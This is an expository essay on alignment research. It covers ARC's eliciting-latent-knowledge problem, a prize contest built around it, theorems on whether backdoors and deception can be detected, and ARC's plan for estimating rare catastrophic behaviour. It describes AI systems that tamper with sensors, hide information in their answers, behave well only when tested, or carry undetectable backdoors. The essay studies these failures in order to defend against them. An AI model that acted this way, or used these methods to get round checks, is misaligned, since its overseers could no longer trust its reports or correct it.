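The best worked example of the procedure is the report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) by Christiano and colleagues. It describes the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery for protecting a diamond from thieves. A part of the AI called the predictor takes in a camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs a prediction of the video that would follow. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, another model is trained to imitate their judgements, and the system carries out the actions that this model scores highest.

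Many of the action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge only the video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or puts a false picture in front of the camera, scores as well as one that stops the thief. This can happen even if the AI doesn't want the diamond gone, because the search is for plans whose videos look good. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool every camera, and it seems unwise to keep adding sensors to guard the diamond against the system that is supposed to protect it.

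The predictor can forecast what a hacked camera will show only if the predictor's internal activity somehow reflects the hacking. The reporter is meant to extract that information. During the reporter's training, a weak AI runs the vault, which keeps the situations simple.

To analyse how this could go wrong, the researchers assume that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which variables depend on which, with probabilities for each dependence. The human net might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A direct translator would go through the points, find the diamond and choose the matching human value.

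The direct translator uses everything the predictor works out, whereas the human simulator needs only the actions and the predicted video. Their training errors are equal as long as every label is right. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the direct translator matches only 99% of them, while the human simulator can match them all by copying the mistakes, which gives it a lower training error. The report mostly assumes perfect labels, which makes the builder's task easier.

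### Three attempts at better data

From here the report proceeds as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a test case, and the builder says what the reporter should do in it. The breaker then describes a bad reporter that the strategy might produce instead. The builder may ask for more detail and try to show that the case is inconsistent or that training would produce the good reporter. If that fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

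The first strategy failed because every label was a human judgement about a video, so a reporter could do perfectly by imitating human judgement. The builder therefore wants examples in which an onlooker would be fooled but the person supplying the label knows the truth. To create them, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to deceive the people watching, and then say what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. An observer checks three others, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. If observers picked three vulnerabilities at random, they would include the right one only 3% of the time, so a reporter that imitated them would do badly in training.

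The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a better observer who checks all hundred. The operator's trick came from ordinary human understanding, so this observer will catch it whenever the predictor does. The new reporter therefore does as well as the direct translator on every training example. It fails later, when the AI uses something no person understands, such as a quirk of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless.

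The builder next proposes improving human understanding. AI assistants could run experiments, propose theories and teach the operator what they find, including the quirk of transistors. The operator could then use that quirk in a training example, which a reporter limited to the old human understanding would label incorrectly. Christiano and colleagues make a large concession to the builder by assuming that the assistants are honest. Methods such as debate, where AI systems argue in front of a human judge, might or might not achieve this.

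This time the breaker argues that the strategy could require too much computation. Gradient descent and human-style science are different ways of acquiring knowledge, and one may require far less computation than the other for a given subject. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold might take much less computation than training a system that can explain to a person why a particular protein folds as it does. Teaching people everything the predictor has learned could then take many times the computation used to train it, which would make the strategy uncompetitive. If computation is kept to a competitive level, people won't learn some of what the predictor knows. A reporter that imitates the best-informed person possible within that limit will pass training, but will miss any tampering that depends on the knowledge people lack.

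If gradient descent is so much more efficient than science, people could perhaps use it to improve their own beliefs. In a proposal called imitative generalization, a search tries possible changes to people's understanding of the world and keeps the one that best helps them predict the videos. The operator adopts that change and uses it to label the examples. No one knows how to do this well, but the researchers again assume that it works.

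The breaker's answer is ontology mismatch. The model of the world that predicts best might not contain "diamond" or "robber", though the builder hopes it will keep both concepts and add facts about transistors. It might describe only atoms, or forecast society through principles that never refer to individual people. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messier possibility, a set of internal variables that no person would recognise as concepts. Someone using such a model could predict every pixel of the video and still be unable to label whether the diamond was in the room.

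The researchers don't regard this as proof that the problem is hopeless. Suppose aliens were simulating our universe and gave us their code and a way to watch ourselves in it. Discovering the rules from scratch might have taken us tens of thousands of years, but with the code we might find ourselves in it within a few years, and the right match could be obvious once we found it. Still, the researchers want a description of how people would recognise the right match for any predictor they might be given. Without one, the builder has a network that predicts well but no reliable way to question it.

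### Penalising the bad reporter

Better data never separated the two reporters, so the builder tries penalising how a reporter computes its answers. Training then minimises *L* + λ*R*, where *L* is the error on the questions, *R* is the penalty and λ sets its weight. Both reporters have the same *L*, so training should favour whichever has the lower *R*.

Complexity is a plausible choice for *R*, but it may stop favoring the direct translator once the predictor is large enough. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas the direct translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept inside the predictor. The human model has a fixed size, but the translation rule may get longer as the predictor gets larger and stranger, until the direct translator is the more complicated of the two. Computing time has a similar weakness. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables,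 an honest answer may require looking at a large share of them.

A cleverer penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes things. The human simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor computes last, so the builder penalises reporters that rely on late steps. The breaker then imagines a robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the robber may or may not take it. The penalty therefore favours a reporter that answers "safe" at that point over an honest one, which needs the later steps to determine whether the diamond is stolen.

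The builder comes closest with consistency checks, which compare the reporter's answers across many different situations. A dishonest reporter might need so much computation to keep its answers consistent that answering honestly would take less. The breaker replies that there may be an easy way to look consistent. Christiano and colleagues call their own argument here "very far from watertight", so this round is better treated as unfinished than as a loss for the builder.

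### What makes a counterexample fair

Nobody expects a real predictor to be a single Bayes net. It will probably mix rules of thumb, several kinds of model and methods no one has thought of yet. Under the rules of the game, the builder still can't dismiss the Bayes net as unlikely. Reasoning with one is logically consistent and physically possible, so the strategy has to succeed for a predictor that works that way. Dismissing unlikely cases would require estimating how often training produces each kind of system, which is the question the procedure is meant to avoid.

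The breaker must also show that the model clearly understands the question, that its answer is clearly wrong, and that it has the information to know this. Suppose a predictor forecasts a perfect picture because it predicts that someone will replace the diamond with a fake. If its reporter says the diamond is still there, the case qualifies. Disputes about whether a half-blocked camera counts as tampered with, or about what a machine can really know, don't qualify. Excluding them keeps the game from becoming a philosophical debate, but it also means that a strategy could survive every permitted counterexample and still behave questionably in borderline cases.

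A story sometimes does fail when detail is added. Before the ELK report, Christiano had challenged imitative generalization by imagining an AI that simulates the world atom by atom. Such an AI could read the training video off the simulated computer that stores it, without learning how atoms relate to people or diamonds. A human-readable version would need all the facts about atoms to predict the video. Adding facts about diamonds would make it longer without improving its predictions, so the search would leave them out.

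The story turned out to be impossible because the computer running the simulation is part of the world it has to simulate, so it would need to track every atom in itself as well as everything around it. Christiano then revised the story. An AI has to model some parts of the world roughly, but its rough model could still be lower-level than ours, or simply alien, which would raise the same difficulty. He has looked for another contradiction in the new version and has not found one. He chose the example partly to show how broadly he is willing to interpret "plausible".

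Many people object to stories like this on the grounds that no neural network would learn to simulate physics or deduce conclusions from a list of axioms. Christiano agrees that real networks will be messier, but he expects powerful ones to take steps that resemble deduction or simulation. He also doubts that a safety method that fails on simple reasoning will succeed on complicated reasoning, and he knows of no method that works because a network is messy. A bigger, messier network is more likely to have some part with a given good property, but less likely to have it in every part. If each of 50 parts independently had a 90% chance of being readable, at least one would almost certainly be readable, but there would be only about a 0.5% chance that all of them were. If a method worked for simple reasoning but failed for complicated reasoning, he would work on the complicated cases next.

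This is a good answer to anyone who hopes that messiness itself will help. It is a weaker answer to the suggestion that real networks share some helpful regularity missing from toy cases, such as a tendency to use human concepts. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) concedes on its website that its approach "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models", but says the approach lets it consider many ideas quickly. How good this trade-off is depends on how much useful structure real networks have, which can't be learned from the game.

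### The prize contest

At the time of the ELK report, Christiano put the chance that the problem has a worst-case solution at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. ARC then invited the public to play builder, offering $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry had to survive every counterexample published so far, so that the breaker would need a new one, but it didn't have to solve the problem.

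By then the counterexamples had produced a list of nine features that a hard case might have. For instance, translating the predictor's variables into human ones could be arbitrarily complicated, imitating a person could be comparatively easy, and some tampering might be undetectable by any later action. An entry had to work when all nine features were present, or show that some were impossible or incompatible.

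The first round brought 30 proposals from 25 people, and *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), lists awards totalling $70,000 to eight of them. By the end of the contest there were 197 proposals. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 received honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000, which was reserved for an idea that was new to ARC and either looked very promising or took a new insight to break.

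The most popular winning idea was to reward the reporter for giving answers that help a second AI, for example one that tries to guess the predictor's internal activity. A human simulator's answers add nothing to what is in the video, so they should be less useful. But a reporter could hide information in answers that people can't check, and twenty yes-or-no answers can encode about a million different messages. Entrants responded by restricting how the reporter could phrase its answers and requiring the answers to be consistent with each other. The breaker then had to suppose that the world contains enough facts with little connection to anything else, like events on the far side of the moon, for a reporter to invent them freely without contradicting itself. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it awarded these proposals prizes.

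Sam Marks proposed that small changes in the world should produce small changes in the answers. In a series of thefts, a robber raises a fake picture in front of the camera, taking one second the first time, half a second the next, and so on. On, say, the tenth attempt, the picture goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, because nearly the same thing happened. The human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". The proposal works if the predictor's internal activity also changes smoothly with the world. If the predictor stored its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" could reverse one, and an honest reporter's answers would then change suddenly too.

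Several entrants suggested training a series of reporters alongside a series of gradually more capable predictors. The Alignment Research Center compared this to a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system which is honest early in training will stay honest because each later update is small. The counterexample uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A simple predictor might track single cells, and a later one might also track gliders, patterns that travel across the grid. Even if the new way of predicting has very little influence at first, the reporter needs a whole new set of translation rules for it, and it could be easier to add a human simulator for that part. The reporter would then be honest about some of what the predictor represents and imitate human answers about the rest.

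ARC found counterexamples to all the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the entries. The proposals resembled one another more than ARC had expected, and most explored approaches it had already considered. Many people working separately arrived at the same few ideas, which is some evidence that the obvious ones have run out. The counterexamples are little evidence of how often a real reporter would mislead people, because a winning entry could fail on a single case that combined all nine features with a tenth that the breaker had just added.

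Nobody has since published a strategy that survives the game. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is no longer pursuing most of the approaches in the ELK report, according to its *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, though it has returned to the vault example with other approaches, as in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

The practical version of the problem is also unsolved. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for steering models on tasks that people can't supervise in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Some methods train on easy examples in the hope that the model will generalize to hard ones, which was the builder's opening strategy. Others use no human labels. The team built datasets around three realistic difficulties and also tried combining the methods. Some combinations did better than the rest, but none performed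 reliably on all three difficulties.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, now back as the centre's executive director, writes that when a model fails, there is still no way to tell from its internal activity that something has gone wrong. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the probes in *Telling FIBS* did well on most models. But *Telling FIBS* gives no argument that they would work on the next model.

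## Whether worst-case assumptions make the problem unsolvable

No published strategy has survived the builder-breaker game, so perhaps none can. The objection to worst-case assumptions is that if the system could be any program, no test or inspection can establish that it is safe.

The charge is correct in this form. Testing fails because, for any finite list of test inputs, some program behaves well on all of them and badly on another. Inspection fails because, as Alan Turing proved in 1936, no procedure can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. A perfect safety inspector would give us such a procedure. For any program, we could write a second one that runs the first sealed off from the world and takes a harmful action when it finishes. We could then use the inspector to check whether the second program is safe, which it is only if the first never stops.

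Turing showed that every method for checking whether programs stop fails on some program. Some programs are still easy to check, such as one that counts to ten, and the claim that every method fails on the programs people actually write would be much stronger. Similarly, a proof that no method works for every system in *C* doesn't establish that no method works for the systems we will build. That would also require showing that the systems we build include the hard ones.

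A neural network also does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output, so an inspector with unlimited time could try every possible input. The formal results about networks are therefore mostly about how much computation inspection takes.

### The theorems in *The Alignment Trap*

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that making AI safe through machine learning rests on a logical contradiction. People use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for behaving well in the world. Yao says that developers would need examples covering every case to teach a network those rules, and that they could produce those examples only if they already had the list. This overstates what learning requires, since the network that learned to add from 992 sums was trained on a far from complete set of examples.

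Yao also proves several theorems, and the most relevant to inspection is that deciding whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. The problem is in coNP because a single input on which a policy does harm is a quickly checkable proof that the policy is unsafe, although a safe policy may have no short proof of its safety. It is "complete" because it is as hard as any other problem in coNP. Yao's proof turns any logical formula into a policy that is safe exactly when the formula is true however you set its variables. A formula with 300 variables has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ settings, and most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid an enormous search on the worst formulas.

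The theorem assumes that the architecture can express such policies, that "safe" means harmless on every possible input, and that the inspector starts from a finished policy. It assumes nothing about training, so we can't infer from it how often training produces a policy that is hard to check. Yao notes that engineers have used formal verification on hardware and software for decades, even though the number of states to check can explode there too.

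Yao extends the result to policies that may fail occasionally. Even tiny error rates matter when a system makes many decisions. One that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails on one in a billion would fail about every 11.6 days. But the theorem covers only tolerances smaller than the lowest non-zero error rate the policy could have. With *m* yes-or-no inputs and all combinations equally likely, that rate is 2⁻ᵐ, because a policy that ever fails must fail on at least one combination. For *m* = 1,000, the theorem therefore applies only to tolerances below about 10⁻³⁰¹. Yao claims that a tolerance of one in a billion is in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system, but the range shrinks as *m* grows, and one in a billion falls outside it from about *m* = 30.

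Outside that range, a developer can test the system on random inputs. If three billion inputs produced no failures, the developer could be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in a billion. Such a test is expensive but possible. But the inputs have to resemble what the system will meet in use, and a deceptive system would behave differently once deployed.

Another of Yao's theorems is that the safe settings of a network's weights have measure zero, so a randomly chosen setting has zero probability of being safe. The proof sketch concerns the boundary between safe and unsafe settings, where a tiny change can make a safe network unsafe. That boundary may well have measure zero, but the safe region need not. If a system has one weight, *w*, and is safe whenever *w* is below 1, the boundary is a single point, but the safe region is every value below it and has more than zero measure.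 In Yao's own experiment, safe policies were rare but did exist. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%.

Yao anticipates the objection that worst cases may hardly ever come up. Programmers use Quicksort, for example, because it sorts nearly all lists quickly, even though it is slow on the worst ones. Yao replies that this reasoning doesn't hold for advanced AI, because a capable system with the wrong aims looks for edge cases, which makes every deployment a worst case. Greater capability makes the system better at finding these cases. It may also behave well throughout testing, and one failure could be irreversible.

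These are good reasons to worry about the worst input, but the hardness theorem is about the worst policy. Gradient descent produces the policy, and Yao's defence does not show that this process favours weights that are hard to check. However, a system that could rewrite itself or design its successor could deliberately choose a policy that is hard to check.

### Obfuscation

Cryptography provides a better argument for the charge. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but people can't work out how. The precise version is called an indistinguishability obfuscator. It is an efficient algorithm that turns a circuit (a program made of simple logic gates) into a scrambled circuit with the same behaviour. If two circuits of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient observer can tell which of them a scrambled circuit came from. Jain, Lin and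 Sahai showed in 2021 how to build such an obfuscator, provided that certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as they seem.

This is a problem for judging a network by reading its weights. Two networks can give identical answers for different reasons, and a probe is useful because it can detect the difference. After scrambling, an efficient reader couldn't tell the two networks apart. The definition doesn't require that a reader learn nothing from the scrambled version, and Boaz Barak and colleagues showed in 2001 that this is impossible for some programs.

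A related result concerns backdoors, which are changes that make a model behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker using one particular training method could plant a backdoor that no efficient inspector could find, even with access to all the weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* recounts this result and treats a deceptively aligned model as a special kind of backdoored model, whose trigger is some clue that training is over. By that analogy, it may be infeasible to tell whether a finished model is deceptive by inspecting it.

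But developers can wait until the model receives an input and then check whether that input is a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed such a defence for models whose outputs change smoothly, and ARC later studied the question more generally.

### Which functions a defender can protect

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned the question into a game about a class of functions that answer 0 or 1:

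1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an original function *f* from the class.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a second function, *f\**, which must differ from *f* on the trigger but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f\** with the trigger, and must say which.

The defender sees a complete description of the function and can win half the time by guessing. In the analogy, *f* is a cooperative model and *f\** is a deceptive one. The trigger has to be chosen at random because otherwise the attacker could take two functions that nearly always agree and call either one the original, and no defender could do better than guessing.

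With unlimited computing time, the best defender's chance of losing is proportional to *d*ε, until it reaches one half. Here *d* is the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For a neural network, *d* is similar to the number of weights.

Suppose *d* is a million and ε is one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues' proof uses a strategy in which the defender runs the suspect function on about 200 million random inputs and trains a new copy on the outputs. The sample has roughly an 18% chance of including an input where *f* and *f\** disagree, which could spoil the copy. The defender therefore trains many copies on separate samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the suspect function's output on the input being checked, the defender reports a trigger. The bound in the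 proof implies that this strategy wins at least about 98.5% of the time.

So the charge fails here even though the attacker may choose any functions in the class. The defender has enough information. What the defender may lack is time, because the learning method in this proof takes exponentially long. The results for a defender who must finish in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, are more mixed:

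| Class of functions | Can a fast defender spot the trigger? | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Any class that a fast algorithm can learn from examples | Yes | ε is small enough |
| Decision trees of polynomial size | Yes, in the time it takes to run one tree | Inputs are uniformly random, and ε is small enough |
| Logic circuits of polynomial size | No, hardly better than guessing | One-way functions and an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator exist |
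| Shallow circuits of polynomial size | Unknown | |

(The password hash in Yudkowsky's dialogue is meant to be a one-way function.)

The defence for decision trees is the most encouraging of these results, because it works by looking at how the function reaches its answer. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A random input reaches any particular leaf at depth *k* with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Suppose the original and altered trees may differ on at most 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs. They differ on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees, so the depths of those two leaves must add up to at least 60, and at least one must be 30 or more. If each tree has 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf that deep less than once in a million times. The trigger's leaf in the original tree is therefore almost certainly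 shallow, and the deep one is in the altered tree. The defender only has to run the tree once and raise the alarm if the leaf is at depth 30 or more.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence and would like more of them, but they have few examples. The obvious extension to logical formulas is to check whether any gate receives an unusual combination of inputs, and this check can miss a trigger completely.

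Only the negative result for circuits supports the charge that worst-case assumptions make the problem unsolvable, since circuits are about as expressive as neural networks. It holds even if the two functions differ on a single input. But it assumes that an attacker deliberately builds an obfuscated circuit and that the defender sees only the finished circuit. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise. ARC isn't much reassured by this, because most trained networks are already obfuscated in the informal sense that people have tried to read them and mostly can't.

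The positive results don't carry over directly to deceptive models either. Majority voting works because the trigger was chosen at random, so fresh samples will probably miss it. A deceptive model would work out for itself when to misbehave, and training a fresh copy might produce the same deception. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) explains that methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback improve average performance on the training distribution but don't give the good worst-case guarantees that Hilton and his co-authors were looking for.

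The impossibility proof does not apply when the defender can see how the function was made. The attacker's construction uses a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily spot the trigger. Similarly, developers can watch the entire training process as well as study the resulting network. The Alignment Research Center concluded that this extra information might make detection feasible even under worst-case assumptions, but it has not proved this.

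### Avoiding the system instead of measuring it

Jacob Steinhardt has replied to a less formal version of the charge. He had heard people argue that experiments won't help with a deceptive AI far smarter than humans, because it could change its internal representations to mislead anyone measuring them. He agreed that nobody could rely on measurements of such a system, and thought anyone who had one would be in hopeless trouble anyway. He sees the main task as ensuring that training stays far from producing one.

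If *C* contains finished superintelligent deceivers, Steinhardt has conceded that the problem is unsolvable. He asks instead for a training process that doesn't produce them. This is reasonable, and it avoids the theorems above, which are all about judging a system after someone has made it. But to steer training away from deception, developers need to measure whether the system is becoming deceptive. Steinhardt's reply therefore relies on an empirically grounded assumption that signs of deception will appear while the system is still too weak to hide them.

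Christiano describes how this could go wrong in *Returning to ARC*. Current systems can already detect when people are evaluating them. If one of them developed ambitious long-term goals, it would do whatever made it look aligned, and training would reward it for that. Further training might then make it smarter without correcting its goals. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will fail before AI is broadly superhuman. By that estimate, Steinhardt's approach is more likely than not to be workable in principle, although Christiano warns that developers could still carry it out badly. He is more pessimistic about superintelligence. According to *Paul Christiano*, Patel's (2026) summary of a podcast interview, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control it.

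### How ARC narrowed its assumption

In 2021, researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) allowed the AI guarding the diamond to be any logically consistent and physically possible predictor, and looked for a way to question it. ARC later described its research as an attempt to combine formal verification with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs. In 2025, it adopted the more concrete goal of predicting a network's average behaviour better than one can by running the network on random inputs.

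The reason for that goal is that the worst behaviour may be too rare to see. Suppose developers have a detector that flags a model's catastrophic outputs. To train the model to make catastrophes as rare as possible, they need to know how often catastrophes happen. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which the detector fires only if three separate conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Developers who only ran the model and counted would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one, but if they knew about the three conditions, they could estimate each probability separately from a few million runs and multiply the results.

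This saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. Suppose that on one input in a billion the model recognizes an opportunity to seize control, which makes all three conditions true at once. The rate of each condition rises from 1 in a million to about 1.001 in a million, a change that a few million runs could not detect. But the probability of a catastrophe becomes about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate that assumes independence. A deceptive system is the sort of common cause that would produce such a correlation, so the evidence for independence has to come from how the model works.

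ARC calls its central conjecture the matching sampling principle. If you estimate a network's average output by running it on 1/ε² random inputs (10,000 for ε = 0.01), the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. ARC conjectures that every architecture has an estimator that does at least as well in about the same time by reasoning from the network's structure, provided it is given a suitable explanation no longer than roughly the network's list of weights. The explanation is in a formal language that a computer can use, and people needn't be able to understand it.

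As it stands, an explanation could cheat by simply stating the answer. ARC therefore splits the input into a context, *c*, and a remainder, *x*, and asks for the average over *x* once someone has picked *c* at random. There are far too many contexts for a short explanation to list all the answers. Writing *G* for the estimate, *M* for the network's output and E and Var for averages and variances, the requirement becomes:

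E*c*[(*G*(*c*) − E*x*[*M*(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² · E*c*[Var*x*(*M*(*c*, *x*))]

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC hasn't managed to define. The main idea is that the estimator may never assume that behaviour it hasn't seen resembles behaviour it has. Suppose a network takes 100 yes-or-no values as input, and a simple argument from its structure suggests an average output of 0. The estimator tries 100 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Extrapolating from this sample would give an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator answers 100/2¹⁰⁰, which is practically 0, because it counts the 100 outputs it has seen and has no reason to change its estimate of 0 for the rest. Even if the network always outputs 1, the estimator needs an explanation of why before it can give that answer. This restriction is counterintuitive, but it makes sense because a model might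 behave well in every test only because it detects that it is being tested.

In the basic version of the principle, every possible setting of the weights has an adequate explanation. This version still covers the worst case, but it doesn't provide a way to find the explanation. In the version that ARC calls "train and explain", every training algorithm has a companion algorithm that runs alongside it, uses a similar amount of compute, and builds up the explanation as the weights change. The error then has to be small only on average over the random choices made during training. If the companion uses as much compute as training itself, the total compute doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

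This narrows *C* from every consistent predictor to only those networks whose internals somebody has observed during training. The guarantee also now holds only on average, which makes it closer to an empirical claim than to a worst-case one. That is acceptable if nobody is choosing the random numbers to cause harm, and Shlegeris and Pope agree that this is true of gradient descent.

### Watching structure form

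*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the Alignment Research Center's plan as of June 2026, though Michael Winer, the ARC researcher who wrote it, speaks only for himself. Developers would monitor training to detect structure as it enters the weights, and convert each piece into advice for the estimator. They would then use the estimator to work out how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, and train the model to lower that estimate. They could do this without ever seeing an example of a catastrophe.

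Winer thinks obfuscation would make it infeasible to extract everything a model knows from its finished weights, but that one might capture each fact by watching the model as it learns. Suppose a model discovers that some chemical makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer. That discovery would also go into the advice, so an estimate of the chance of catastrophe would reflect it even if no human knew the chemistry. This also deals with the weak point in Steinhardt's reply, because the overseer is supposed to learn as fast as the model, and the model should therefore never outgrow it.

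Winer hopes to turn hard cases into average ones. A trained network looks very unusual compared with a network with random weights, but with the right description it might look like a typical example of another kind of network. The estimator could then treat whatever the description doesn't capture as random. This approach depends on what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, the belief that there is always some structural reason when a simple calculation gives a badly wrong prediction.

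The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made most of its progress on untrained networks. Its main method tracks the means, variances and correlations of a network's activity from one layer to the next. These low-order statistics are enough for a wide network with random weights, but they may not be enough for a trained one, because training can put the important information into complicated correlations among many neurons. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which studies multilayer perceptrons, one of the simplest kinds of network, lists what remains unsolved. Even with random weights, nobody knows whether such estimates can match the efficiency of sampling in very deep networks, or in narrow ones when the accuracy must be very high. Trained and adversarially chosen networks are harder still, and will probably require access to the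 training process or to the way the adversary chose the network. ARC has launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

Winer says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also spent little time on what the model should be aligned to, which he considers the most neglected part of the plan. An optional component would distinguish outcomes that are good from those that only look good because someone has hacked the cameras, as in the SmartVault. He can't say how this component would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, the reply to a question about scale was that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard.

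Another gap is real-world data. Reasoning about a model's weights cannot reveal how often users ask for help with homework, so somebody has to measure it. Winer justifies using such data on the grounds that gradient descent has optimised the model to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, whereas nothing has optimised the world in that way, unless someone has poisoned the data. ARC thus makes a cautious assumption about the model and an empirically grounded one about its surroundings. This division seems sensible, if the two can be separated.

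### The critics' doubts and ARC's replies

A theoretical researcher who left ARC in January 2025 could see no principled way to decide which facts ARC's method may accept as given. If you type "Barack" into a language model, it continues with "Obama". The explanation lies in American history rather than in the network, so the method has to accept some facts as given. But if it could also accept as given that the model behaves nicely whenever someone asks it to, it would not check the behavior it was supposed to check.

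In 2026 ARC gave a clearer reply. It no longer accepts any fact about pure computation as given. It had once been willing to treat the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact, but now expects to derive how much losing the queen lowers a program's chance of winning. Only facts about the input data may go unexplained, and the method gives priority to simple ones. It could select "Obama follows Barack", which takes up a tiny part of a network, but wouldn't select "this model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model itself. This is an improvement because simplicity could in principle be calculated, whereas before someone had to decide which facts could go unexplained. ARC has yet to test the method on a model trained on real data.

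The former researcher also worried that a search for good explanations would waste effort. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned about gravity. The search might rediscover Newton's theory and run out of resources before reaching the deception. When he left, ARC hoped to solve this with a scoring rule that would direct the search towards whatever mattered, and he thought nobody knew how to write one. ARC now says that it doesn't need one for the network's own computations. It wants a single explanation, about as large as the network, that helps with typical questions about it. Unimportant detail is left to the estimator, which can use more computing time when a question requires it. ARC still has to choose which facts about the data to model, and it aims for roughly those that the network has learned.

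A sceptic in the same discussion also argued that a search for explanations has to do more than imitate gradient descent. Gradient descent learns useful things without being told how to divide its capacity, but it may also learn scheming. The search must reliably reveal any such scheming, even though doing so needn't make the explanation simpler. ARC's newer replies rely on the idea that a complete account of the learned structure would include any scheming. The main dispute is whether such an account is feasible to produce.

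Both sides agree that if an AI builds another AI to do its job, an explanation that ends with "the new system is competent and wants to protect the diamond" is useless, because it would also fit a system that only wants the cameras to show a diamond. ARC doesn't promise that an aligned AI will build aligned successors. ARC's replies don't address one practical difficulty. The method has to run from the start of training, but a company might keep refining a base model that it made years earlier. The former researcher thought that ARC might then have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

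Christiano divides the plan into two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network was, which he rates at less than 50–50. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. The former researcher put the chance of success at roughly zero. He admitted that this might sound overconfident, but wrote that with so much at stake, he would have gone back if he thought the chance was any higher.

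## How far findings about present systems carry over to later ones

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for a method that would work almost regardless of what training produces. Most machine-learning researchers rely instead on what they can learn from the systems they already have, and expect much of it to hold for the next ones. That expectation is an inference with four steps:

1. **Regularity:** the systems trained so far share some property.
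2. **Cause:** something about how developers build or train them produces it.
3. **Persistence:** later systems will share that cause.
4. **Exceptions:** certain changes would remove the cause or overpower it, and none of them has happened.

Suppose a company has trained six models and none has sabotaged its work. After *n* successes in *n* tries, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of another at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which gives the seventh model a 7/8 chance of behaving too. But the rule treats the models as interchangeable. If the first six behaved only because they weren't capable of sabotage, their record is almost no evidence about a more capable seventh. If they behaved because of something in their training that the company will repeat, 7/8 may be too low.

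Companies already draw conclusions about later models from experience with earlier ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that experience with the company's earlier models makes severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment unlikely in the models it covers. The report lists limitations to this reasoning, including that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic also supports the claim with separate arguments based on how it trained the covered models and how they did in its alignment assessment.

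### Steinhardt's three examples

In 2022, Jacob Steinhardt named three findings about neural networks that he expected to still hold after large changes in the technology, and enough time has passed to check whether they have.

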